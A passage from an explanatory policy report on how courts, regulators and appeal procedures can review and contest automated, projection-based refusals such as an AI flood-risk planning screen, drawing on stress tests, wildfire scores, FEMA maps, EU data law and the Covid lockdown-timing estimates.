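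Nobody can enforce these duties in court because the order creates no legal rights. A senior political appointee in each agency handles alleged breaches, so in Bovens's terms, the forum is part of the organisation that has to explain itself.

The Energy Department picked a small group of scientists, its Climate Working Group, to write a report questioning mainstream findings on greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health. In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such groups to hold open meetings, keep open records and have a fair balance of views. The Wildlife Society (2026), an association of wildlife professionals that criticised the report, reads the ruling as barring agencies from using the report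 as a technical basis for action, although it remains public.

Young faulted the department for how it had chosen the authors and for keeping their work from the public, so he did not need to decide whether the report was right about the climate. This could matter for an automated screen, because whoever picks the models and their weights has the same kind of influence as an expert panel. However, the Act covers committees that advise the federal government, so a software company that quietly chooses five flood models for its customers would normally fall outside it.

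### Permission can fail as well

Courts can also fault an authority for approving a project. In 2022 the Mount Pleasant coal mine in New South Wales received approval to double its output and keep digging until 2048. *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the expansion would add about 870 million tonnes of carbon pollution, 98% of it from customers burning the coal. A group of local residents challenged the approval, and in October 2026 Australia's High Court ruled for them by three judges to two.

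State law required the planning commission to consider conditions that would keep greenhouse gas emissions as low as practicable, and the majority held that the commission had not considered such conditions for the emissions from burning the coal. The judges did not find that the mine would do too much harm. Conditions on the mine's own operations could have affected only about 17 million of the 870 million tonnes. *A New Frontier for Project-Based Climate Litigation* (Hilson, 2026) explains that the commission had to show it had considered conditions to limit the emissions, not just say it had considered the emissions.

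The commission won on the issue of projected harm. A lower court had ruled against it for failing to consider how the changing climate would affect the area around the mine. But all five High Court judges found that the commission had properly considered the mine's likely environmental impacts, according to *High Court rules on climate change (and it's a win!)* (Bulling, 2026), an account from a group that campaigned on the case.

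The residents' lawyers expect the decision to have effects around the world. But Hilson notes that much of it depends on very specific wording in the state's law, and lawyers quoted in Law360 Australia's *High Court Emission Ruling's Narrow Focus May Blunt Impact* expect that wording to limit its reach. The mine has not closed. Xinhua's *Australian High Court rules authorities must consider climate impacts of fossil fuel* (2026) reports that the state had separately extended its life to 2032 two months earlier. By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in May 2025 that an agency reviewing a new railway for Utah's oil did not have to study the effects of the drilling and refining at either end.

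The Australian ruling concerns conditions, which matters for a screen that can only accept or decline. Under a law like the one in New South Wales, a court could invalidate such a screen's approvals as well as its refusals.

### Which of these tests could an AI's refusal pass?

Disclosure should be the easiest requirement for an AI system to meet. Courts upheld the polar bear and seal listings partly because officials had been frank about the weaknesses of their models, and software can do this more consistently than a busy office. For each refusal, it could record the scenario, the percentile, the models and their weights, the likely error alongside the margin by which the action failed, and the decisions that other reasonable settings would have produced. Such a record is most useful for a hydraulic model, whose equations an engineer can read, and much less useful for an AI emulator. A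 judge couldn't tell from a list of the emulator's training data whether it projects warmer land because the sea is warmer or merely because the carbon dioxide figure has gone up.

Giving adequate reasons is harder. Under the *Chenery* rule, courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, and English courts are also wary of explanations that officials produce once a case has begun. A one-line refusal would therefore leave the council with very little to defend. Asking a language model for a fuller account a year later would not fix this, because the new text might have little to do with the calculation that led to the refusal. The council would have to give its reasons with the decision and address opposing evidence, as the EU's Council had to address its scientists' advice. If the developer's hydrologist has submitted a survey showing that the ground is 20 centimetres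 higher than the figure used in the model, a refusal that ignores the survey would be hard to defend, however good the model is.

Better software can't supply the legal authority for caution. Bengio and colleagues' 2024 guardrail keeps every theory that is still plausible and follows the most pessimistic one. Ginsburg rejected a very similar policy of choosing the higher-risk value whenever several were plausible. A guardrail with a low $\alpha$ would probably be unlawful under a statute based on what is "likely", but might be proper under one that requires a margin of safety. A public body would need legal advice on which kind of statute it was applying before it set $\alpha$.

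A published rule doesn't fully solve the problem for a council. English courts let public bodies adopt policies, but a body with discretion must stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A screen that refused every scheme above a set depth, without letting an officer consider unusual ones, could break that principle even if the depth was reasonable. The German parliament could impose an automatic curfew because it was making the law, while a council applies law made by others. A council avoids this difficulty if it treats the screen's output as advice or a default, and an officer reads the file and adopts or rejects the screen's reasons. It probably isn't enough for the officer to approve whatever the screen recommends.

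Letting the AI choose the rule is the hardest arrangement to defend. The German court gave parliament room for error because voters had elected it, and the company that supplied the screening system could not claim the same room. An AI that chose its own percentile threshold would be deciding how much risk the public should bear, and the court in *Pfizer* would not leave that decision even to a committee of scientists.

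## How can someone who has been refused challenge the model?

Judges seldom rerun a model, so a developer whose estuary project was blocked because of a flood projection needs a way to dispute that projection outside court. American banks can ask their supervisor to reconsider a stress test, Californian homeowners can appeal a wildfire score, and European borrowers can contest an automated credit refusal. These procedures differ mainly in which part of the decision people can dispute.

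### Four things to dispute

A refused applicant can dispute the facts about the site, the model, the choice and weighting of models, or the decision rule and its threshold.

The facts entered into the model are the easiest thing to challenge. If the council's data puts the ground 30 centimetres too low, a surveyor can measure the correct height in a day, and nobody needs to understand the flood model to correct the entry. The developer only has to know which figure the screen used.

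Disputing the model takes much more. Suppose the developer thinks the model lets water through a railway embankment that would really hold it back. A hydraulic engineer would need the model's files, the software to run them and probably several weeks. A written description of the model wouldn't be enough, because the engineer has to add the embankment to the model and rerun it to see whether the site still floods.

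To dispute the choice and weighting of models, the developer needs results from models the council left out and has to know which models share code. In the earlier example with five models, counting the three that shared code as one turned a refusal into an approval. The developer also needs a statistician's skills, which an expert on estuaries may not have.

Any resident can challenge the decision rule without knowing flood science, for example by arguing that a 0.5% yearly chance of flooding is too strict a limit for houses. But they have to know the figure and reach whoever set it, which in England means ministers, not the council.

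Correcting a floor height in the model helps one applicant, while correcting an embankment changes the result for every site behind it. The embankment correction may also show that some sites the screen approved are more dangerous than it calculated. Few applicants would pay for that work on their own.

### How a bank challenges its stress test

Every year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, estimates how much the largest banks would lose in a severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such scenarios are not forecasts, so its results are projections in the strict sense. They cover only nine quarters, compared with 44 years for the estuary projection.

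The results determine how much *capital*, money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses, each bank must hold. Supervisors measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. The *stress capital buffer* is an extra layer on top of the minimum:

$$\text{buffer}=\max\bigl(2.5\%,\ (c_0-c_{\min})+d\bigr)$$

Here $c_0$ is the bank's capital ratio at the start of the test, $c_{\min}$ is the lowest ratio the models project, and $d$ is a year of planned dividends as a percentage of the same risk-weighted assets. A bank whose actual capital falls into its buffers faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and some bonuses. It can at first pay out up to 60% of its recent income, and that share drops in steps to zero as its capital falls further. This arrangement is the closest working example of an automatic block that depends on projections.

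On 27 June 2025 the Federal Reserve gave Morgan Stanley a preliminary stress capital buffer of 5.1%. Banks have 15 days to request reconsideration, and Morgan Stanley got an extension to 14 July. The Fed accepted two of the bank's 14 arguments, rejected the other twelve and cut the buffer to 4.3%, according to its *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley’s preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025).

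Morgan Stanley (2025) put its total capital requirement after the cut at 11.8%, compared with an actual ratio of 15.0%. The requirement would have been 12.6% without the cut, so the bank was far from the automatic limits either way. The cut still freed up $800 million for lending or dividends for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

One successful argument concerned a group of loans that Morgan Stanley values at market prices. The Fed's assumptions fit the bank's unusual mix of loans poorly, so its model placed too many of the losses early in the projection. The Fed replaced those assumptions with lower ones drawn from the loss records of Morgan Stanley and other large banks. The other argument concerned the hypothetical failure of the bank's largest trading partner. Morgan Stanley wanted the Fed to assume that the bank would recover more than 10% of what this partner owed. The Fed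 kept the 10% figure but dropped the partner from the test, because it resembled the governments and development banks that the test already excluded.

The twelve failures show how narrow the review is. The reviewers looked for errors and asked whether each model was "operating as intended, within the bounds of the Board's published policies". Morgan Stanley, for example, objected that the Fed based its projection of the bank's losses from events such as fraud partly on total assets, ignoring the bank's mix of business and internal controls. The Fed replied that the model covered the whole industry and was never meant to capture those factors. The bank also objected that two models counted the same trading losses twice. The Fed accepted that the models might overlap, but considered this consistent with the purpose of testing a sudden market shock separately.

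Morgan Stanley could win a challenge by showing that a model did not work as intended on the bank's portfolio, but not by showing that a different model would be better. If the estuary council reviewed refusals this way, it could reject the complaint about the railway embankment simply because its model was never meant to include embankments.

A council should copy one feature of this process, the use of expert reviewers who had not built or run the models. But the reviewers still worked for the Fed, and the Fed refused the bank a hearing, saying that its staff had already met the bank several times and no important facts remained in dispute. It published its reasons but blacked out many of the figures and the trading partner's name, so an outsider can't check whether the concessions were right.

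Morgan Stanley was only the second bank to win a lower buffer this way, according to Hill's *Morgan Stanley Gets Fed Capital Buffer Break After Review* (2025). No bank has a reason to ask for a higher buffer, a point Fed governor Michael Barr made after the board's unanimous vote. American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* quotes him as hoping that the board would also adjust requirements "when they are too low".

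### Opening the models to everyone

For years the Fed described its models only in outline, partly because it worried about banks copying or gaming them. In December 2024 banking groups sued, arguing that the Fed should have let the public comment on its models and scenarios. The Fed had promised to allow public comment just before the suit, but Hintze (2026) credits the lawsuit with prompting the reform. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, saying that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

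The Federal Reserve followed with a detailed proposal in October 2025, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*. The board would publish the equations and coefficients of its 21 models every year, along with its reasons for choosing them and the alternatives it had considered. It would publish each year's scenarios in October and take comments for at least 30 days. It would also invite comments on any material change to a model, meaning one that could move a single bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average bank's by 0.1.

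Anyone can comment, including academics and depositors, and they can question the models and scenarios that a bank's appeal doesn't cover. But the definition of a change excludes recalculating a model's coefficients from new data, however far the results move, so a bank's buffer could rise noticeably without anyone having a chance to object.

In February 2026 the board froze every bank's buffer until 2027 so that it could use the comments to correct its models before setting new requirements. It still ran the 2026 test on 32 banks, but the results did not affect their buffers. The freeze was fair to banks that distrusted the old models but less fair to anyone relying on the buffers for protection, because even a bank that had become riskier kept its old buffer. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in its results that loan balances had grown by around 10% in 2025.

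The Fed adopted the stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will also average each bank's results over two years, according to the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍). The averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. Barr voted against the reforms, warning that they would significantly weaken the test.

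The main objection to disclosure is that banks will tailor their holdings to the test. A bank that knows the scenario has a 39% fall in commercial property prices could sell its property loans shortly before the Fed takes its snapshot and buy similar ones afterwards. This would lower its projected losses without reducing its real risk. To guard against this, the Fed proposed moving the snapshot from 31 December to 30 September, before it publishes the scenarios, although this makes the data a quarter older.

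That only deals with temporary changes. A bank that has the equations can also move permanently into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and if many banks do so, they will all be exposed to the same error. Public comment might reveal the error first, but banks have little reason to point out errors in their favour.

In the estuary case, a developer who learns the threshold and raises the floors by 30 centimetres to clear it has done what the council wanted, because the higher floors keep water out. Another developer might pass the test by calling the ground floors garages, but the houses would be no safer once residents turned the garages into bedrooms. Keeping the model secret would hinder both developers equally, so the council would do better to publish it and attach a condition about the garages.

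### Appealing a wildfire score

California homeowners can appeal the wildfire score an insurer uses to set their prices. The California Code of Regulations' *Consideration of Mitigation Factors; Wildfire Risk Models*, in force since October 2022, requires the insurer to give each customer or applicant the score in writing, explain it and mention the right to appeal. Homeowners can appeal by letter or phone, and the insurer must acknowledge the appeal within ten days and decide it within 30. If the homeowner still disagrees, the state's insurance department can help.

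An appeal is most useful for correcting facts. Insurers have to charge less for homes with protections defined in the regulation, such as fire-rated roofs, enclosed eaves and fire-resistant vents. If the insurer's records show open eaves but the owner has enclosed them, a few photographs might resolve the appeal. An owner could also argue that the model misjudges the hillside behind the house. But the insurer, which often bought the model from another company, decides the appeal itself, and the regulation doesn't require it to change the model.

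California has separate rules for the model itself. Insurers must submit any wildfire model they use for rates to the state's insurance commissioner, and the public can inspect it, including the data and computer programs, even if its developer claims it is a trade secret. Under a 1988 ballot measure, members of the public can also take part in proceedings over an insurer's rates and recover reasonable costs if they make a substantial contribution. This division of labour is sensible because homeowners can check details of their own houses, such as the eaves, while the prospect of payment gives specialists a reason to check the model's equations.

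The regulation covers the price of insurance but doesn't require anyone to sell it. A family whose insurer refuses to renew could win an appeal over its score and still have no policy.

In 2025, California passed SB 429, which provides for universities to develop a public wildfire model if the legislature funds it. Florida has had a public hurricane model for years, and its regulators use it to check the rates insurers propose. A homeowner's expert could run a public wildfire model and compare the result with the insurer's score, though the model wouldn't by itself give the homeowner a right to the more favourable result.

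### Zillow's scores

Homeowners had no comparable way to challenge the First Street scores for flood, fire and other climate risks that Zillow added to its listings in 2024. The scores didn't block any sales, but owners and estate agents complained that they put buyers off, seemed arbitrary and couldn't be contested. In November 2025, after complaints from the service that supplies many of its Californian listings, Zillow removed the scores from more than a million listings and left a link to First Street's site.

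The head of that service was suspicious of whole neighbourhoods with a 50% chance of flooding within the year, in places that had not flooded for 40 or 50 years. That is a good argument, and it needs no flood model. If the yearly chance really had been 50% throughout, the probability of 40 dry years in a row would be

$$0.5^{40}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

so either the score was wrong or something about the place had changed drastically. The same argument is almost useless against a low figure. At a yearly chance of 0.5%, the English planning limit, 40 dry years have a probability of 82%, so an owner's memory of them says very little about whether the site passes.

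First Street defended its models by pointing out that it had rated over 90% of the homes that burned in the January 2025 Los Angeles fires as at severe or extreme risk. This is encouraging, but a map that rated every home in the city as at extreme risk would have reached 100%. The owner of a low-risk house that was rated high-risk needs to know how many homes with high-risk ratings did not burn.

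Removing every score from the site was a poor substitute for an appeal. It helped owners whose scores were wrong, but it also helped owners whose scores were accurate, and buyers lost a warning they might have needed. A procedure for correcting individual scores might have kept the accurate ones on the site, though it couldn't have satisfied sellers who objected to any score at all.

### Bringing a rival model

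Federal flood maps in the United States are open to a more ambitious challenge. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) produces these maps, which determine where owners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance. The maps describe present risk and do not project how the climate will change it by a year such as 2070.

An owner who thinks a house stands higher than the map implies can send FEMA a surveyor's measurements and ask it to take the house out of the flood zone. FEMA charges no fee for this, but the owner has to pay the surveyor. When FEMA proposes new flood levels for an area, owners and local governments have 90 days to appeal. They have to identify any error they claim in measurement or arithmetic. If they think the method is wrong, they have to submit another analysis, certified by a qualified engineer or surveyor, and show that it gives a more accurate flood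 level. A local government that still disagrees with FEMA can take the dispute to a panel of independent experts.

New York City challenged FEMA's proposed flood maps in 2015. Its engineers argued that FEMA's storm model had mishandled tides and had not been properly checked against past winter storms. They calculated that the maps put the flood level more than two feet too high in many places and wrongly placed 26,000 buildings in the flood zone. FEMA agreed in 2016 to redo the maps. For years afterwards, the 2007 maps still determined who needed insurance, even though both sides knew they were out of date.

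| Procedure | Facts | Model | Choice of models | Rule and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-test reconsideration | Yes | Only where it misfires on that bank | No | No |
| Public comment on stress tests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the scenario |
| California wildfire appeal | Yes | Possible, but the insurer decides | No | No |
| Federal flood-map appeal | Yes | Yes, with a better analysis | Yes, if another method does better | No |

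The flood-map procedure applies the right test to a model, because FEMA can't win merely by showing that its model ran as intended. But owners can't appeal the standard itself, a flood with a 1% chance in any year. Requiring a better analysis is also a heavy burden, because an owner may be able to show that the model is unreliable but not be able to build a more reliable one. That burden could be impossible to meet for the sea level in 2070, because nobody can yet check which analysis is closer to the truth. A council should accept a narrower challenge, which shows that the model is too uncertain to resolve a difference as small as the one that decided the case.

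### What European law adds

European data protection law is broader because it applies across industries. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that computers make alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

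A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans (C-634/21). SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a council risk scores about people might itself have to answer for the scores if council officers nearly always follow them.

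In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a refused person can find out (Dun & Bradstreet Austria, C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the firm had used the data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

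An explanation of that kind would be valuable at the estuary. "The scheme would have passed if the floors were 21 centimetres higher" gives the developer a claim to check and a height to build to. But it also directs attention to the site and away from the model, so a developer could know exactly how high to build without knowing that the 5.2-metre figure came from three copies of one code.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies where an organisation relied on a high-risk system from the Act's list and the decision seriously affects a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right still applies if an officer signs off on it. But Article 86 doesn't give people a right to have the outcome changed.

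The EU has postponed the rules for the systems on that list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These rules include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter and took effect in August 2026, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the classification rules too. People therefore probably can't make much use of Article 86 until December 2027. As of December 2026, someone in the EU who wants to contest an automated refusal would mainly rely on the GDPR.

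In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given organisations more freedom to make automated decisions since February 2026, but they must still tell people about significant ones, let them comment, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the result. These safeguards apply where there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation shouldn't be able to avoid them by having an officer click "approve" without reading the file.

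### Who is left out

These protections probably don't cover the developer of the forty houses. The GDPR protects human beings, and a housebuilder is usually a company. Even a family that wants to build its own house might struggle to use the GDPR, because it would have to show that a projection about a piece of land is information about the family. The AI Act's list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not planning permission or insurance for buildings.

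Companies usually have other routes, as Morgan Stanley did, and the developer can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate. In England only the applicant can bring a planning appeal, so the people who would have bought the houses can't appeal, and neither can a neighbour who thinks the screen was wrong to approve a scheme. The neighbour would have to persuade a court that the council acted unlawfully.

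Like complaints, appeals can gradually make a screen too lenient if only refused applicants can bring them. Suppose a screen wrongly refuses 50 schemes and wrongly approves 50 dangerous ones. If half of the wrongly refused applicants win on appeal, the screen's errors fall from 100 to 75, but all 50 dangerous approvals remain and now make up two thirds of the errors. The appeals have worked as they should, but they don't protect the people those approvals put at risk.

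FEMA's 2011 map put Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on a river in Texas, in a flood zone, but FEMA removed 30 of the camp's buildings from the zone between 2013 and 2020 after the camp appealed, the Associated Press reported in July 2025. A flood that month killed 27 campers and counsellors. It may have been much larger than the flood the map describes, so the deaths don't prove that FEMA was wrong to grant the appeals. But nobody in the appeals process represented the children who would sleep at the camp.

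A council could reduce this imbalance by publishing each application to change the facts or the model and letting others respond. In large cases, it could also appoint someone to argue for future residents, but the added cost would make little sense for an appeal over a garden office.

### Is a right to contest worth the cost?

*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, argues that individual challenges catch mistakes that general audits miss, and that people deserve a say in decisions about their own lives even if the system is accurate on average. It also distinguishes laws that lay down a procedure from laws that only announce a right. The GDPR mostly announces a right and leaves companies to work out the details. California's wildfire rule, with its 10-day and 30-day deadlines, is much closer to a procedure that a homeowner could use.

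Their argument about mistakes is strongest for facts, because the owner of a house often knows more about it than any database does. It is weaker for the model, and the reason is mainly money. An applicant who cares only about the financial return will pay for a challenge if

$$p\,L>c$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning, $L$ is what the refusal costs the applicant and $c$ is the cost of the challenge. Suppose a rival flood study costs £15,000 and has a 10% chance of success. A housebuilder who stands to lose £1 million would pay up to £100,000 for it. A household that stands to lose £30,000 would pay at most £3,000, so it gives up, although its case is exactly as good.

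If one error in the model leads to twenty such refusals, the households lose £600,000 between them. A 10% chance of recovering that money is worth £60,000, four times the price of the study, but no household will commission the study alone. The council could pay for one study when several applicants raise the same doubt, or refund the cost of a challenge that exposes an error, as California does in its rate proceedings.

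Without such help, a right to contest favours people who can afford engineers. NBC News found in 2014 that FEMA had moved more than 500 waterfront properties out of the highest-risk flood zone, many of them blocks of expensive flats, and that some owners had cut their premiums by up to 97%. Some of those changes were probably correct. But maps of poorer places probably also had more than a few errors that nobody there had paid to look for.

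AI may make it cheaper to challenge a refusal but lengthen the wait for a decision. In 2025 a British service called Objector offered AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. The same technology could write an appeal against a refusal just as cheaply, and a capable agent could perhaps rerun a public flood model overnight. If thousands of people did this, the council would need many more reviewers, or would be tempted to have another AI read the appeals. That AI could reasonably check a surveyor's figures, but if it used the same flood model as the screening system, its opinion on that model would be worth very little.

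Delay is less of a problem for long-range harms than it first seems, because the block stays in place during a challenge and the future residents are as safe as before. The wait hurts the applicant instead. American law on credit-card disputes does the opposite by letting customers withhold a disputed payment while the bank investigates. A council can't let forty houses go up during a challenge, so it owes the developer an answer by a fixed date. The Fed took about eleven weeks to answer Morgan Stanley.

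On balance, the case for a right to contest a refusal is good, but different kinds of challenge need different procedures. Correcting a factual error should be free, quick and open to everyone. An objection to the model should get a slower review by people who did not build it, and others with the same problem should be able to join. The threshold for refusal is a choice about how much risk the public should accept, so an applicant should be able to argue for an exception, but changing it for everyone should require a public consultation.

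### What a refusal would have to contain

The record that a court would want, with its scenario, percentile, models, weights and margins, is most of what a challenger needs as well. Some things have to be added before anyone can use it. At a minimum, the council's refusal of the forty houses would have to give:

- every fact about the site that the screen used, with its source and date, and how much each one would have to change to alter the verdict;
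- the exact version of each flood model, and a way for the developer's engineer to run it with different assumptions, under a confidentiality agreement if it belongs to a private company;
- the result from each model, including any the council considered and rejected, with a note of which ones share code;
- the threshold, who set it and under what legal power;
- any change to the scheme that would turn the refusal into an approval, or a statement that the council looked for one and found none;
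- the name of the body that can correct each of these things, and the deadline for asking it.

The last item is difficult because the council can correct a floor height, but the flood models, the sea-level projections and the 0.5% limit belong to three other bodies. A developer might have to approach all four while the time for a planning appeal runs out. It would be fairer for the council to accept the whole challenge and pass each part to the body responsible, with the appeal deadline paused until the answers come back.

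A private supplier may refuse to let anybody run its model. The council could then appoint an independent engineer to test it on the developer's behalf, much as a European court can examine a trade secret without disclosing it. If the supplier won't allow that, the council shouldn't use the model to refuse people automatically, because no one outside the company could show that it was wrong.

The deadline also has to suit the person making the challenge. Morgan Stanley had about two weeks to begin its challenge, and it had a department of people who build such models. A family given a one-line refusal would need most of that time just to find an engineer.

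## How can a block be checked once time has passed or the model has changed?

Suppose the developer loses every challenge and nobody builds the forty houses. No family will be flooded there in 2070, whether the screen was right or wrong, because no family will live there. The lack of flooded homes therefore can't show whether the block was needed.

Some blocks are harder to check than others. Refusing permission to build houses on a coastal field doesn't change the sea, so if a surge flooded the field in 2070, a surveyor could measure how deep the water stood where the ground floors would have been. Closing shops during an epidemic changes the epidemic, so anyone who wants to know what the closure achieved has to use another model to estimate what would have happened without it.

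Even watching the field is a slow way to check the refusal, because land with a low yearly chance of flooding can stay dry for decades. If the chance were 2% a year, four times the English planning limit, the field would still have a 41% chance of staying dry for 44 years. A dry field in 2070 would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the refusal was a mistake.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

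Computer scientists use the term *selective labels* for data in which outcomes appear only for the actions that somebody allowed. A standard example is bail, where nobody learns whether a defendant the judge kept in jail would have returned for trial.

Suppose a council uses an AI to screen 1,000 applications for riverside extensions. The AI allows 800, forecasting that 2% of them will flood within ten years, and refuses the other 200, forecasting that 30% of them would. Ten years later, 16 of the 800 have flooded, as forecast. If the forecast for the refused sites was also right, the refusals prevented 60 floods. If the true figure was 3%, they prevented six, and 194 people were refused unnecessarily. The council's records are identical in both cases, because they contain flood outcomes only for the extensions that were built, where the forecast was accurate.

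Outcomes at sites where officers overruled the screen may be a poor guide to the risk at sites that stayed blocked, because officers presumably overruled it where they saw some reason to, such as a garden wall missing from the data. Suppose they overruled 20 of 200 refusals and one of those extensions flooded. That 5% rate would suggest that the screen exaggerated the risk sixfold, but it may not apply to the other 180 sites.

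### Forecasts that change what happens

A *performative prediction* is a forecast that changes the thing it forecasts. In the earlier example, a flood forecast helped make itself true by leading lenders to abandon a district. Epidemic forecasts often help make themselves false, because frightened people stay at home.

Suppose an epidemic would kill 8,000 people if nobody changed their behaviour, and that a published forecast of $f$ deaths makes people cautious enough that

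$$\text{deaths}=8{,}000-0.6f$$

A forecast of 8,000 deaths leads to 3,200, so it looks two and a half times too high. If the modellers correct it and forecast 3,200 for the next, identical wave, people take fewer precautions and 6,080 die. The only forecast that comes true is 5,000, since $8{,}000-0.6\times5{,}000=5{,}000$. An auditor who scored the modellers on accuracy alone would prefer that forecast, although it leads to 1,800 more deaths than the forecast of 8,000.

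The modellers could avoid this problem by publishing a projection that 8,000 people will die if behaviour stays the same. That statement is correct, but the deaths that follow can't confirm it, because people will have changed their behaviour. A reviewer would have to estimate how much their caution changed the result. Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic faced roughly the same task.

### The 23,000 deaths

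On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to limit their contacts, and on 23 March it announced a lockdown. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wrote in the executive summary of its report on political decisions that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* repeats the number without a range.

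The percentage came from evidence by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and from a paper he co-wrote. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted a model to records of deaths, hospital patients and tests, then reran it with different lockdown dates. They estimated that locking down a week earlier could have reduced deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. That range means about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths than the original 48,600.

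In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, told the Inquiry that "established" overstated how certain the result was. It had also asked Ferguson what the model compared. The paper had not made clear that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 figure therefore doesn't measure how many lives an earlier legal order alone would have saved.

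The regulator did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about timing. In the reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the word was "too definitive" and pointed out that the main report used "estimated" and "could have". The Inquiry kept its finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which it said rested on all the evidence it had heard. It also introduced stronger checks on the statistics in its summaries.

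Other critics object to the model itself. Wood and Wit, in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt it to test its assumptions. Knock and colleagues had represented the spread of the virus with a line that could bend only at twelve dates, which they chose to match government announcements and measures, so it could not closely follow any changes in behaviour between those dates. Wood and Wit let the line bend at any point to fit the data, and changed two assumptions about how quickly the disease progresses. In their version, each infected person was probably infecting fewer than one other person on average some days before the lockdown began. If so, the lockdown can't have turned the epidemic around.

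They also argue that nobody could separate the effects of five measures introduced within three weeks from one another or from the weather. They conclude that there is "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. Their own version fits the hospital data imperfectly, and they don't claim that the lockdown had no effect.

This is a serious objection to crediting the lockdown order with the 23,000, but a weaker one to the claim that earlier action of some kind would have saved many lives. If infections slowed mainly because people were voluntarily cautious, the same caution a week earlier would still have prevented a week of rapid growth.

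A much simpler calculation supports the broader claim. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases were growing by a factor of about 1.21 a day before any measures took effect. Removing seven days of that growth reduces the later total by

$$1-\frac{1}{1.21^{7}}\approx74\%$$

Their full simulation also gave 74%, or about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. They also cite two UK estimates of about 28,000 and 30,000 fewer deaths. For Italy, *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths by 44%.

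The agreement between these calculations is weaker support than it looks, because they all seem to assume that people would have responded to the same measures in the same way a week sooner. People might have responded differently, since in early March there were fewer deaths in the news to frighten them. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026), the academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson similarly object that the model has to assume how the public would have reacted. They are wrong to add that the estimate never appeared as a peer-reviewed study, since Knock and colleagues published theirs in *Science Translational Medicine*.

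The answer also depends on the date up to which deaths are counted. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not suggest the death toll for the whole pandemic would have been lower. Earlier action probably would have saved thousands of lives by July 2020, but no one has shown how many of those people would have survived the following winter.

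A council that reviewed its screen could make the same mistakes. It might credit the refusals with preventing flood damage when a new sea wall had prevented it, or stop counting damage before the refused families had moved to another flood plain.

### A damage estimate withdrawn

A refusal can also lose its basis because the model behind it turns out to be faulty. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published an estimate in *Nature* that climate change would make incomes 19% lower by the middle of the century than they would otherwise be. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, writes climate scenarios that banks use to test themselves. Within seven months, it had adopted the study's damage function for converting warming into lost income (NGFS, 2024).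 Its projected losses then rose to 15% of world output by 2050 and 30% by 2100, three times its earlier estimates, according to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*.

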